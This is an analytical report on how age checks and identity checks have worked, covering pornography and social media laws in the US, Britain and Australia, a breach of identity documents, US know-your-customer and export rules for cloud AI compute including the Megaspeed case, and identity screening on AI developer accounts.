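Louisiana passed a law in 2022 that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages from 1 January 2023. By January 2026, 25 US states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Britain, which had dropped a similar scheme in 2019, began enforcing a wider one in July 2025, and in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. Earlier checks had run into trouble because courts thought they went further than necessary, users moved to services that did not check, and thieves took the stored records. The newer laws have done better in court and leave less stored data, but they have had much less success in keeping users from moving to services that do not check.

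### Two American rulings, twenty-one years apart

In 1998 Congress tried to impose age checks nationwide with the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show under-17s sexual material harmful to them. A site could defend itself in court by showing that it had asked for a credit card or an adult access code. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, and the Supreme Court upheld the block 5–4 in 2004. The majority thought that filters installed by parents would probably restrict adults less and work better, partly because filters also catch foreign sites. After a trial, the lower courts blocked the law permanently, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's last appeal.

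On 27 June 2025 the same court upheld a Texas age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The justices used a less demanding test than in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). The 2004 test, strict scrutiny, requires a law to serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it and be the least restrictive way to achieve it (The 19th, 2025). The 2025 test, intermediate scrutiny, requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, so a law can pass even when a less restrictive alternative exists.

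The Texas law covers commercial sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The federal appeals court let it stand after asking only whether it had a rational basis, the most lenient test. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which falls between those two tests, although The 19th reported that it had endorsed the appeals court's standard. The vote was 6–3, with Justice Clarence Thomas writing for the majority, according to SCOTUSblog.

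Thomas reasoned that adults' right to see this material does not include a right to see it without proving their age. In his view, a state may keep it from children, and requiring proof of age is an ordinary part of doing so, as it is when a shop sells alcohol. He treated the 1998 law as a ban because a website broke it by publishing the material and could raise its age check only as a defence. He also noted how much smartphones and video streaming had changed children's access since 2004.

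Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, they argued that the Texas law burdens adults' speech because of its content, and that four earlier rulings had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws. Kagan accepted that the law might have passed that test, but she objected that Texas no longer had to show that it couldn't protect children just as well with less burden on adults.

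Courts struck down South Korea's comment rule, Mexico's phone register and the 1998 Act under a test that asks whether less restrictive alternatives exist. The Texas law did not have to pass that test. The ruling therefore does not settle whether filters work better than age checks, and it is not evidence that age checks had become effective. It concerns only material that states may lawfully keep from children, so it also leaves open whether they can require age checks on social media or, as some bills now propose, on AI chatbots.

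### Where the American visitors went

Pornhub, the most visited pornography site, responded to the state laws by blocking all visitors from those states, including adults willing to prove their age. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) lists only two exceptions among the 25 states. In Louisiana an outside company checks ages, and in Ohio Pornhub argues that the law doesn't apply to it. The next two largest free video sites, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and carried on without checks, apparently expecting state laws to be hard to enforce abroad.

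Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to measure the response to state age-check laws. They compared states that had passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without one, used to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were 51% lower than the comparison predicted, while searches for a large non-complying site were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The results held up when the team repeated the analysis under many other reasonable assumptions, following a plan registered in advance.

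The 51% and the 48% are percentages of different totals, so they do not nearly cancel out. Google locates searchers by their internet address, so anyone already using a VPN drops out of the state's count. This may make the fall for the complying site look larger than it was.

Brown and colleagues avoided that problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults who had installed tracking software. The records assign each device to its owner's home, so a visit through a VPN still appears in the right state. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had withdrawn with devices in other states, from 16 weeks before the withdrawal to eight weeks after. They then worked out what happened to the time people had spent on the 25 most used sites.

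| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that never checked | 2.29 | about 50 |
| Continued at complying sites, mainly through VPNs | 1.41 | about 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 0.49 | about 10 |
| Stopped | 0.49 | about 10 |

Complying sites had accounted for 2.39 minutes. Of that time, 59% continued, and half of the rest moved to another site. The formula for the share that a check really excludes then gives

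(1 − 0.59) × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.2

so restrictions removed about a fifth of the time people had spent at the sites that obeyed. As a share of time at all 25 sites it was only a tenth, because the sites that ignored the law already had half the audience.

Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN use from the time people still spent on complying sites. People may have spent some of that time reading Pornhub's notice or passing a lawful check at another site, though the researchers think these amounts were small. Their data also miss private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, whereas most people watch pornography on phones.

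The larger problem is that the panel contains no children. The laws were not meant to exclude adults, so the one-tenth drop in viewing is mostly a drawback by the laws' own aims, unless one thinks that less pornography is good for adults too. The evidence on teenagers is indirect and contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44 and used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would do the same. But viewing on desktop computers fell further in homes with children than in other homes, which may mean that children on the family computer gave up more easily.

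### Britain's second attempt

The Online Safety Act 2023 fixed two defects in the scheme that ministers had abandoned. It covers social networks as well as pornography sites, and the regulator, now Ofcom, can fine companies. The main duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025. Between July and December of that year, 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). One person may have passed checks on several services, so this isn't a count of people. Monthly checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because sites keep a record of who has passed.

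Most of these checks did not need an identity document. On the pornography services in Ofcom's sample, 68% of completed checks used software that estimates age from a face. Email and mobile network checks each made up 12%, even though few sites offered them. Digital identity services, which can let a user prove their age once and reuse the result elsewhere, made up 2%. One company dropped them after a week because users were giving up halfway. The median cost to the service was about 6 pence a check, and no service in the sample paid more than 30 pence.

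The ten most popular pornography sites all now check the ages of British visitors. In June 2026, 64 of the top 100 did so, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British visitors entirely, and 26 still showed pornography without a check. The number of top 100 sites with checks has been falling since January 2026, because sites without checks have become popular enough to displace some of them. The ten largest sites receive only about a fifth of British visits to adult sites, and a quarter or fewer of the sites with little traffic had checks.

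Daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after Britain's checks began, a much bigger drop than in the American browsing data. The British law probably had more effect, since the largest sites complied and stayed open. But Ofcom's traffic data, unlike the American data, leave out people who connected to a VPN before opening a site. If Brown and colleagues had been unable to see VPN use, they would have recorded a fall in hours of about 40% instead of 10%. An unknown part of the British drop may therefore be people who kept visiting through a VPN.

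The rise in VPN use has lasted, although Ofcom's early figures suggested otherwise. They showed daily users of VPN apps doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November 2025, and a government-commissioned survey still repeated them in July 2026. Ofcom has since changed its data supplier and now estimates 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025, using data extracted in May 2026. The figures don't break down how many of the extra million users are children and how many are adults avoiding face scans on pornography sites.

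There is still almost no data on how often age checks wrongly refuse adults. On the pornography services in the sample, an average of 65% of users who completed a check were judged to be adults, ranging from 44% to 96% across services. The others were children, adults whom the software judged too young, and people who may have passed by another method soon afterwards. The pass rate for credit card checks was 40%, but adults without a valid credit card also fail these checks. Appeals could help separate these groups, but only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld, and many offered no appeals.

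By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had added checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £700,000 for having no checks and £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, and its site then introduced checks. Such fines are an improvement on the 2017 law, under which the regulator relied largely on card companies and blocking orders. Even Pornhub, which complied early, stopped accepting new British users in February 2026, and in September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether its owner, Aylo, was meeting its duties.

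### How many British children get through

Survey results vary widely depending on what they count as an age check. BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 for its government-commissioned survey, *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026). Ofcom asked narrower questions in two surveys of its own.

| What children say they have done | Share | Ages and source |
|---|---|---|
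| Got past any age check, including a typed birth date | 39% | 11–17, BMG Research |
| Chose a service because it had no age check | 37% | 11–17, BMG Research |
| Got past a check by changing their apparent location | 10% | 11–17, BMG Research |
| Used a VPN to reach age-restricted services | 7% | 11–17, BMG Research |
| Used a VPN for content or features meant for older people, past six months | 5% | 11–17, Ofcom |
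| Got past a strict check, past year | 5% | 13–17, Ofcom |

Most of the circumvention children reported involved checks that take the user's word for it, such as a tick box or a typed birth date, which Ofcom does not accept as effective. Borrowed documents seem to be rare. Of the 24% of children who had pretended to be someone older, 11% had used a parent's or relative's identity document, which is under 3% of all children. Children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher, so the true rates are probably higher. Among children in the survey who had used a VPN, 43% said a parent paid for it, so VPN use is a poor measure of circumvention.

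For younger children, Ofcom used device tracking, which doesn't depend on memory. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. About 8% visited a pornography site. Half of those reached only sites with checks, and the other half, about 4% of the panel or 28 children, visited 121 sites that had pornography on open display. Of all visits, 87% lasted under 30 seconds, and many of these presumably ended at the check. One child accounted for more than half of all the time spent, and Ofcom left that child out of the combined figures. Because the numbers are so small, these shares could easily shift in another sample.

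Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one done before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. A check can sharply reduce children's visits to one site while they find others.

Supporters of the checks can accept all of this if, like Margot James when she defended the abandoned scheme, they mainly want to prevent accidental encounters. On that view, the checks haven't failed if a 16-year-old gets around them with a VPN or an older brother's help. The tracking study gives this position some support, since a child who lands on a checked site now usually sees a notice and leaves, but it cannot show how many of those visits were accidental. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once, which Ofcom takes as a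 sign that they were looking for pornography.

Accidental exposure to pornography seems to be more common on social media. In the BMG Research survey, 40% of the children who had recently seen explicit sexual content came across it while scrolling, and 25% while searching. When ministers dropped the 2017 scheme, they cited its failure to cover social media, which the new Act fixed on paper. In practice, four of the nine social media services that Ofcom examined try to infer a user's age from their behaviour, a method whose accuracy Ofcom seriously doubts. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks was 70% before the duties began and 73% after, but that category also includes violence, bullying and self-harm, so it is only a rough measure of exposure to pornography. On a separate question, the share who had seen something inappropriate that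 upset them fell from 29% to 24%.

The supporters' case is fairly strong for children who stumble on a large pornography site, but weak for the feeds where children spend more of their time, mainly because many services don't yet run proper checks.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. eSafety, the online safety regulator, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reported a further 300,000 by March 2026.

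These totals are a poor measure of how many children left, because one child can have accounts on several platforms and can open a new one after losing another. Platforms closed nearly two accounts for every Australian aged 8 to 15. There are only 2.5 million people in that age group, according to a post by the regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, quoted in Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*.

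Surveys of children are a better guide. eSafety's *Early days* (2026) compares answers from November and December 2025 with those from March and April 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. Some platforms were already closing accounts during the first survey, so the real fall may be slightly larger.

Use fell by five percentage points, less than account ownership did. More than 80% were still using social media, and most of those aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, according to Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban*. Since 42% had accounts, many of the others must have been watching without one or using somebody else's. The law forbids platforms to give children accounts, but it doesn't cover children who watch videos without logging in.

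Few of these children had to get around an age check. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reported that about half of those still using the platforms said nobody had ever checked their age. In eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions*, a survey of 898 parents in early 2026, the most common reason for a child still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked about the child's age. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age*, a compliance update from March 2026, found that some platforms had invited users who had already declared themselves under 16 to take an age check. Some also let children repeat the same check until they passed.

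Repeated attempts can defeat a fairly good age check. If software mistakes one under-16 in ten for someone older, five independent attempts would let through 41% of under-16s (1 − 0.9⁵). The true figure would be lower because attempts with the same face are not independent, but a platform that allows unlimited retries cannot rely on the error rate its supplier advertises.

Inman Grant called the account closures early wins, and Biometric Update commented that it was never reasonable to ask for perfection. That is fair, given that the survey took place three months in. The regulator has since moved towards enforcement against five platforms. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that it needs evidence that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that some children still have accounts. eSafety's evaluation will follow more than 4,000 children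 and families over two years, so later results may differ.

Britain announced its own restriction on social media for under-16s in June 2026 and expects it to begin in spring 2027. Ofcom has already explained which checks it would regard as effective (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*). The lower age makes checking harder, because 16-year-olds cannot hold the credit cards that show someone is at least 18, and they may not have a driving licence or passport either. The rule is likely to depend heavily on estimating age from faces, which is least certain for people close to the age limit.

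### Why Discord's supplier had 70,000 people's documents

On 3 October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had attacked an outside customer support company, which it later named as 5CA. Discord then identified about 70,000 users whose photographs of government identity documents may have leaked, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photographs. The difference between counting users and counting photographs can hardly explain a gap of nearly thirty to one, and each side had an interest in the figure it gave.

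The support company held the documents because it used them to review appeals. A user who disagreed with a decision about their age could send a photograph of an identity document for a person to review. The people exposed were therefore users who had appealed, probably including many adults whom the first check had wrongly refused. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell checks, told Ofcom that the support system had not been designed for such sensitive material.

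The breach was far smaller than the one at SK Communications in 2011, which exposed about 35 million South Koreans. One reason is that fewer services now build up large stores of identity data, whereas South Korea's comment rule had required websites to keep identity records. Of the services Ofcom questioned, one pornography site said its supplier kept face images and documents for up to an hour. A social media service kept data for 72 hours in most cases and never for more than 30 days, and two others processed the face image entirely on the user's device. These short storage times are the companies' own descriptions, however, and Discord's users would not have expected a support contractor to hold their passports.

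Fortune (2026) reported that after the breach, Discord tested another supplier, Persona, which could store users' submissions for up to seven days. Discord said that only a small number of users took part in the test.

Ofcom now wants every service to offer appeals and track how many succeed. Wrongly refused adults need a way to appeal, and the counts help measure wrongful refusal. But an appeal often requires a person to review an identity document, which face estimation was meant to make unnecessary. Deleting the document as soon as the reviewer decides would limit what a thief could take, but it would also leave the service with nothing to re-examine if the user or Ofcom later questioned the decision.

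## Customer checks for cloud computing power, 2021–2026

Someone who fails an age check can open another site within seconds, but the developer of a large AI model has fewer alternatives, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of those chips, and a handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones. The chips need a building with an industrial power supply, and renting enough of them costs millions of dollars.

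Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, looks easier to control than speech or video. An inspector can walk into a data centre and count chips. A seller can spend a week investigating a customer who will pay a million dollars a month, whereas a British age check costs a few pence. A cloud company can also cut off a customer later.

These advantages apply only to large customers. A hacker can work from one ordinary server, which rents for a few dollars a month and looks much like the one running a small shop's website. American officials first proposed customer checks for cloud companies because of hackers and added AI later. The two targets need very different checks.

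### The 2021 order on foreign customers

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs US export controls, explained the reasoning in a later proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent from foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on. A reseller that doesn't record its customers' identities can't help investigators identify them.

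The order borrowed the customer identification programme from banking. Cloud companies would record a customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. Banks do not have to collect login addresses under their identification rule. A sudden change in these addresses may show that an account has changed hands, which a one-time check would miss. The addresses would also give the cloud company a record of where its customers work from.

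The order also let Commerce restrict accounts from an entire foreign country if many people there used American cloud services for attacks or resold them to attackers. Such a restriction would have shut out lawful customers along with hackers.

When Commerce asked for comments in September 2021, it received 21. The 1998 bank proposal had drawn more than 250,000, but far more people have bank accounts than rent servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the commenters generally supported verifying customers, though most expected the rules to burden providers. They reported that cloud companies did not all collect the same details, but usually asked for an email address and a payment method. Some predicted that the checks would fail because capable hackers know how to avoid them. Others warned that the country restrictions would send business to foreign cloud companies.

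The prediction about hackers is probably right for those who can buy a stolen identity, since the price matters little to someone planning to steal a company's designs. The check would still stop careless attackers and give investigators a place to start, but every foreign customer would have to go through it.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a different kind of check in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, meant to find the few customers who rent enough compute to develop frontier models. Cloud companies would identify customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report high-risk ones to the government. Officials would set the threshold with the industry and adjust it over time so that it covered only frontier development.

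They argued that controlling rented compute is more precise than controlling chip sales. An exporter who has shipped a chip cannot easily get it back, while a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer uses and suspend access at any time. They also expected the reports to warn the government of sudden advances in AI and to help close gaps in export controls.

A threshold removes most of the burden on lawful users, but it creates a way to evade the check. A developer could rent just under the threshold from each of several companies, and no single company would see the total. Splitting a training run this way is slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but splitting is easier for work that divides into independent pieces, such as generating training data or answering users' questions. To catch this, companies would have to report customers below the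 threshold, and the government would have to add up the reports.

### The January 2024 proposal

Later in October 2023 President Biden signed an order on AI that extended the 2021 order to resellers and large training runs. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published proposed rules to carry out both orders and took comments until 29 April.

The customer identification programme would have covered foreign customers of any size. American cloud companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers verify customers, since a hacker could otherwise avoid the check by renting from a reseller. A hacker could also claim to be American to avoid the check.

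The duty to report training runs was much narrower. A cloud company would have to tell Commerce when it knew of a deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce was to decide which models counted. Until then, the Biden order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) on a sufficiently powerful group of connected chips.

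Cloud companies could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they followed good security practices to deter abuse. Some commenters thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose. The argument for exemptions is that watching for attacks can catch a hacker whose false passport is good enough to pass an identity check. But Commerce would have to judge each company's security programme, and companies have an incentive to overstate the quality of their own.

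Many commenters asked for freedom to judge risk for themselves, as banks do. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that at least some companies would face compliance costs, and proposed standards that varied with a company's size, complexity and product risks. This flexibility would help small providers, but hackers could look for the providers with the lightest checks.

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reports on training runs. The identity checks were based on his own 2021 order, so they could have gone ahead, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

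### Why renting was outside the export rules

US export controls already restricted who could buy advanced AI chips, particularly in China, but put few limits on who could rent them. The Commerce Department advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

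In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and allied governments. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, so this is another regime that was dropped before it had any effect to measure.

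### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already applies while Commerce collects comments until 19 January 2027. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on chips by renting them in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI. The rule covers only compute; a June 2026 order deals with access to the models themselves.

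The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new section 744.24 of the US export regulations. The section requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule just by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials decide licence applications case by case.

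#### How much compute is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 such chips:

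12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. One from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation can score about 40,000, so about 300 are enough, or just over four of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them.

Renting 760 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. Running at full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 6% of the Biden order's interim threshold. The 2026 rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a model that reaches that threshold in a few months.

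The Biden order's threshold was based on the total computation in a training run, whereas the 2026 rule's is based on the capacity available at once. A customer could therefore rent 380 H100s for 180 days, do as much computation as 760 could in 90 days, and never cross the 2026 threshold. However, a data centre can measure capacity much more easily, because it doesn't have to know what the customer is doing.

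An operator cannot get under the threshold by dividing chips between connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Three unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would apparently all be below the threshold. The lack of a connection would seriously hinder training one large model, but would be a much smaller obstacle to running many copies of a finished model.

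#### What a seller has to know

A company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre serving these customers above the threshold. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A company that makes reasonable checks and is deceived has a defence.

Chip exporters, chip factories and data centres must all investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A chip exporter selling to a data centre must also investigate the data centre's customers, even though some of them may not have signed up yet.

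Even after the sale, a data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it starts to provide compute above the threshold to companies from the listed countries. Those already doing so when the rule began have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions. Morrison Foerster says the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are "contestable", so some data centres may be wary of revealing them by applying for a licence.

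The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This exemption covers a large lawful use, but it depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the data centre may know that only from what the customer tells it.

### A narrower check than the one for every customer

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule both require cloud companies to know their customers, but they affect very different numbers of people.

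| Scheme | Whose identity matters | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, 2021 order and 2024 proposal | Every foreign customer | None | No final rule found |
| Training reports, 2024 proposal | Foreign customers training large models | 10²⁶ operations in total (interim) | Biden order revoked |
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Customers renting compute on a frontier scale | Adjustable | Proposal only |
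| Section 744.24, 2026 | Companies run from China and other listed countries | 12,000,000 TPP of capacity | In force |

The 2024 proposal would have required an identity check for a foreign student renting one chip for a weekend. The 2026 rule depends on which company controls a large customer, so there is no reason to check the student's passport. It therefore leads to few wrongful refusals of individuals and creates no new store of passport photographs.

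The burden on smaller businesses depends partly on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries combined. If it applies to them combined, fifty small Chinese companies with 20 H100s each would exceed it, and the data centre would need to know who owns its small customers too. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up compute, and to consider separating the chips that serve these customers from the rest. Some data centres may prefer to refuse every Chinese customer, as Pornhub blocked whole American states. A refused customer could turn to a data centre in China, but export controls limit the supply of advanced chips there, so moving is harder than switching to another pornography site.

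The drawback of this narrower check is that it depends entirely on corporate identity. An inspector can compare a person's face with a passport, but a company's official documents can be genuine and still show very little about who controls it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard that question can be even when the customer is large and well known to its supplier. Its website describes it as an Nvidia partner that offers access to H100 systems and Blackwell racks. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted advanced chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

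Megaspeed's identity is clear enough in its company filings, as reported in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, founded in October 2023. Two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies.

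Other accounts focus on Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. AsiaOne cites media reports that she left as managing director in late 2023 after eight months. Yet *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, calls her the chief executive at the time of an inspection in June 2025, and CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes her as the controlling shareholder. These accounts could be consistent if she controlled Swiftdata or returned to the company, but a supplier that read only the register would not have learned of either. Singapore's prime minister said the authorities there had investigated her and released her because they had no basis to prosecute.

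Megaspeed's accounts raised the more obvious question of who financed its growth. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investment in 2024, and $10 million raised the year before. A company can acquire equipment through leases or supplier credit without spending much cash, so the gap isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But somebody else must have financed most of the growth, and an investigator would learn more from knowing who than from the names of two officers. After 1998, American bank regulators gave up on the same question of where a customer's money comes from.

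A size threshold would easily have identified Megaspeed, but the difficulty was in assessing the company once it had been found. Even if chips made up only a tenth of its assets, at an assumed $40,000 each including servers, it would have had about 7,500 of them, or ten times the new threshold in H100 equivalents.

Chips can be inspected and counted, but that helped less than one might expect. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person that June. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A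 full count could show whether chips are missing, but not who had been logging in to the remaining ones.

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Sellers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not state that any chips had been diverted. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is still investigating the company, but only to determine whether it broke Singaporean law.

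Megaspeed has therefore not been proven to be a front company. Investigators had powers no cloud provider has, including access to the supplier's records and the right to inspect, yet after two years on the case they still described the problem as a risk. A cloud provider checking a new customer would have only days, and only public documents to work from.

The blacklist also identifies companies by name. Commerce listed 7Road International as an alias of Megaspeed, which helps if Megaspeed returns to that old name but not if someone registers a new company.

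### Licensing whole countries

Commerce's November rule deals with part of this problem by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because of the risk that chips will be diverted from there. The exception is companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, which are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Commerce can add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

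This is a reasonable response, because front companies are hard to tell from real ones. It lets officials check before the chips leave, when refusing is easy. But it burdens lawful companies in those five countries, just as a comment rule aimed at a few abusers burdened every Korean commenter. A hospital group in Brazil now has to wait for a licence because Commerce suspects other companies. The requirement also gives front companies a reason to set up in a sixth country or acquire an American parent.

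### How easy it is to buy an anonymous company

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how well corporate service providers, the firms that sell companies, check their customers. International standards require these firms to obtain proof of identity from the person behind a new company. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable shell company, one that exists on paper and does no business of its own. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, randomly varying the wording to see what difference it made.

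In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Roughly half of the responding firms failed to meet the standards that banks had developed over decades.

Providers in tax havens and poorer countries were significantly more likely to ask for proper documents than those in the rich countries that had promoted the standards, such as the United States and Britain. A compliance officer who treats a Cayman Islands company as suspicious and a Delaware company as safe may therefore have the risk backwards. The November rule's exemption for American companies relies on their headquarters being real, which a registered address in Delaware does not prove. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has also excused companies formed in the United States from reporting their true owners to it.

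Reminding the providers of the rules, or of the penalties for breaking them, made them no more likely to comply. They asked for certified documents far less often when the supposed customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

The experiment measured replies to emails, so a firm that did not ask for a passport in its first message might have asked before completing the sale. Some firms that never replied may have been refusing a suspicious customer, in which case the replies understate compliance. The figures are also more than a decade old, and some countries have since tightened their rules. Britain, for example, has published the names of people with significant control over companies since 2016. But a buyer needs only one willing provider. If one provider in twenty still sold untraceable companies, a customer could expect to find one after about 20 emails.

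If a shell company costs $5,000 to register and maintain, that is less than half of 1% of one month's rent for 760 H100s. The expense therefore does little to deter a large customer from using a false corporate identity.

The findings on reminders and money also cast doubt on the "knowledge" test, which relies on sellers asking questions because they fear the penalty for not asking. The providers in the experiment did not respond to that fear. A cloud company has more to lose than a small firm that registers companies, because being put on the Entity List could cut off its supply of chips. But it also has more to gain from not asking, since a data centre with several hundred idle chips would give up about a million dollars a month if a question drove the customer away.

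## Identity checks on AI accounts, 2025–2026

A company that sells finished AI models to the public has too many customers to investigate each one, unlike a data centre with a few large customers. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said in April 2025 that some 800 million people were using its systems (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). That month OpenAI began asking some developers for identity documents. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, began similar checks in April 2026.

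Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic checks everyone. OpenAI mostly asks for a document when a customer wants a stronger model or a riskier function, which is a form of tiered access. Anthropic does this too, and also checks accounts that its systems have flagged. People who fail OpenAI's check usually keep the access they already had, whereas those who fail Anthropic's may lose their account.

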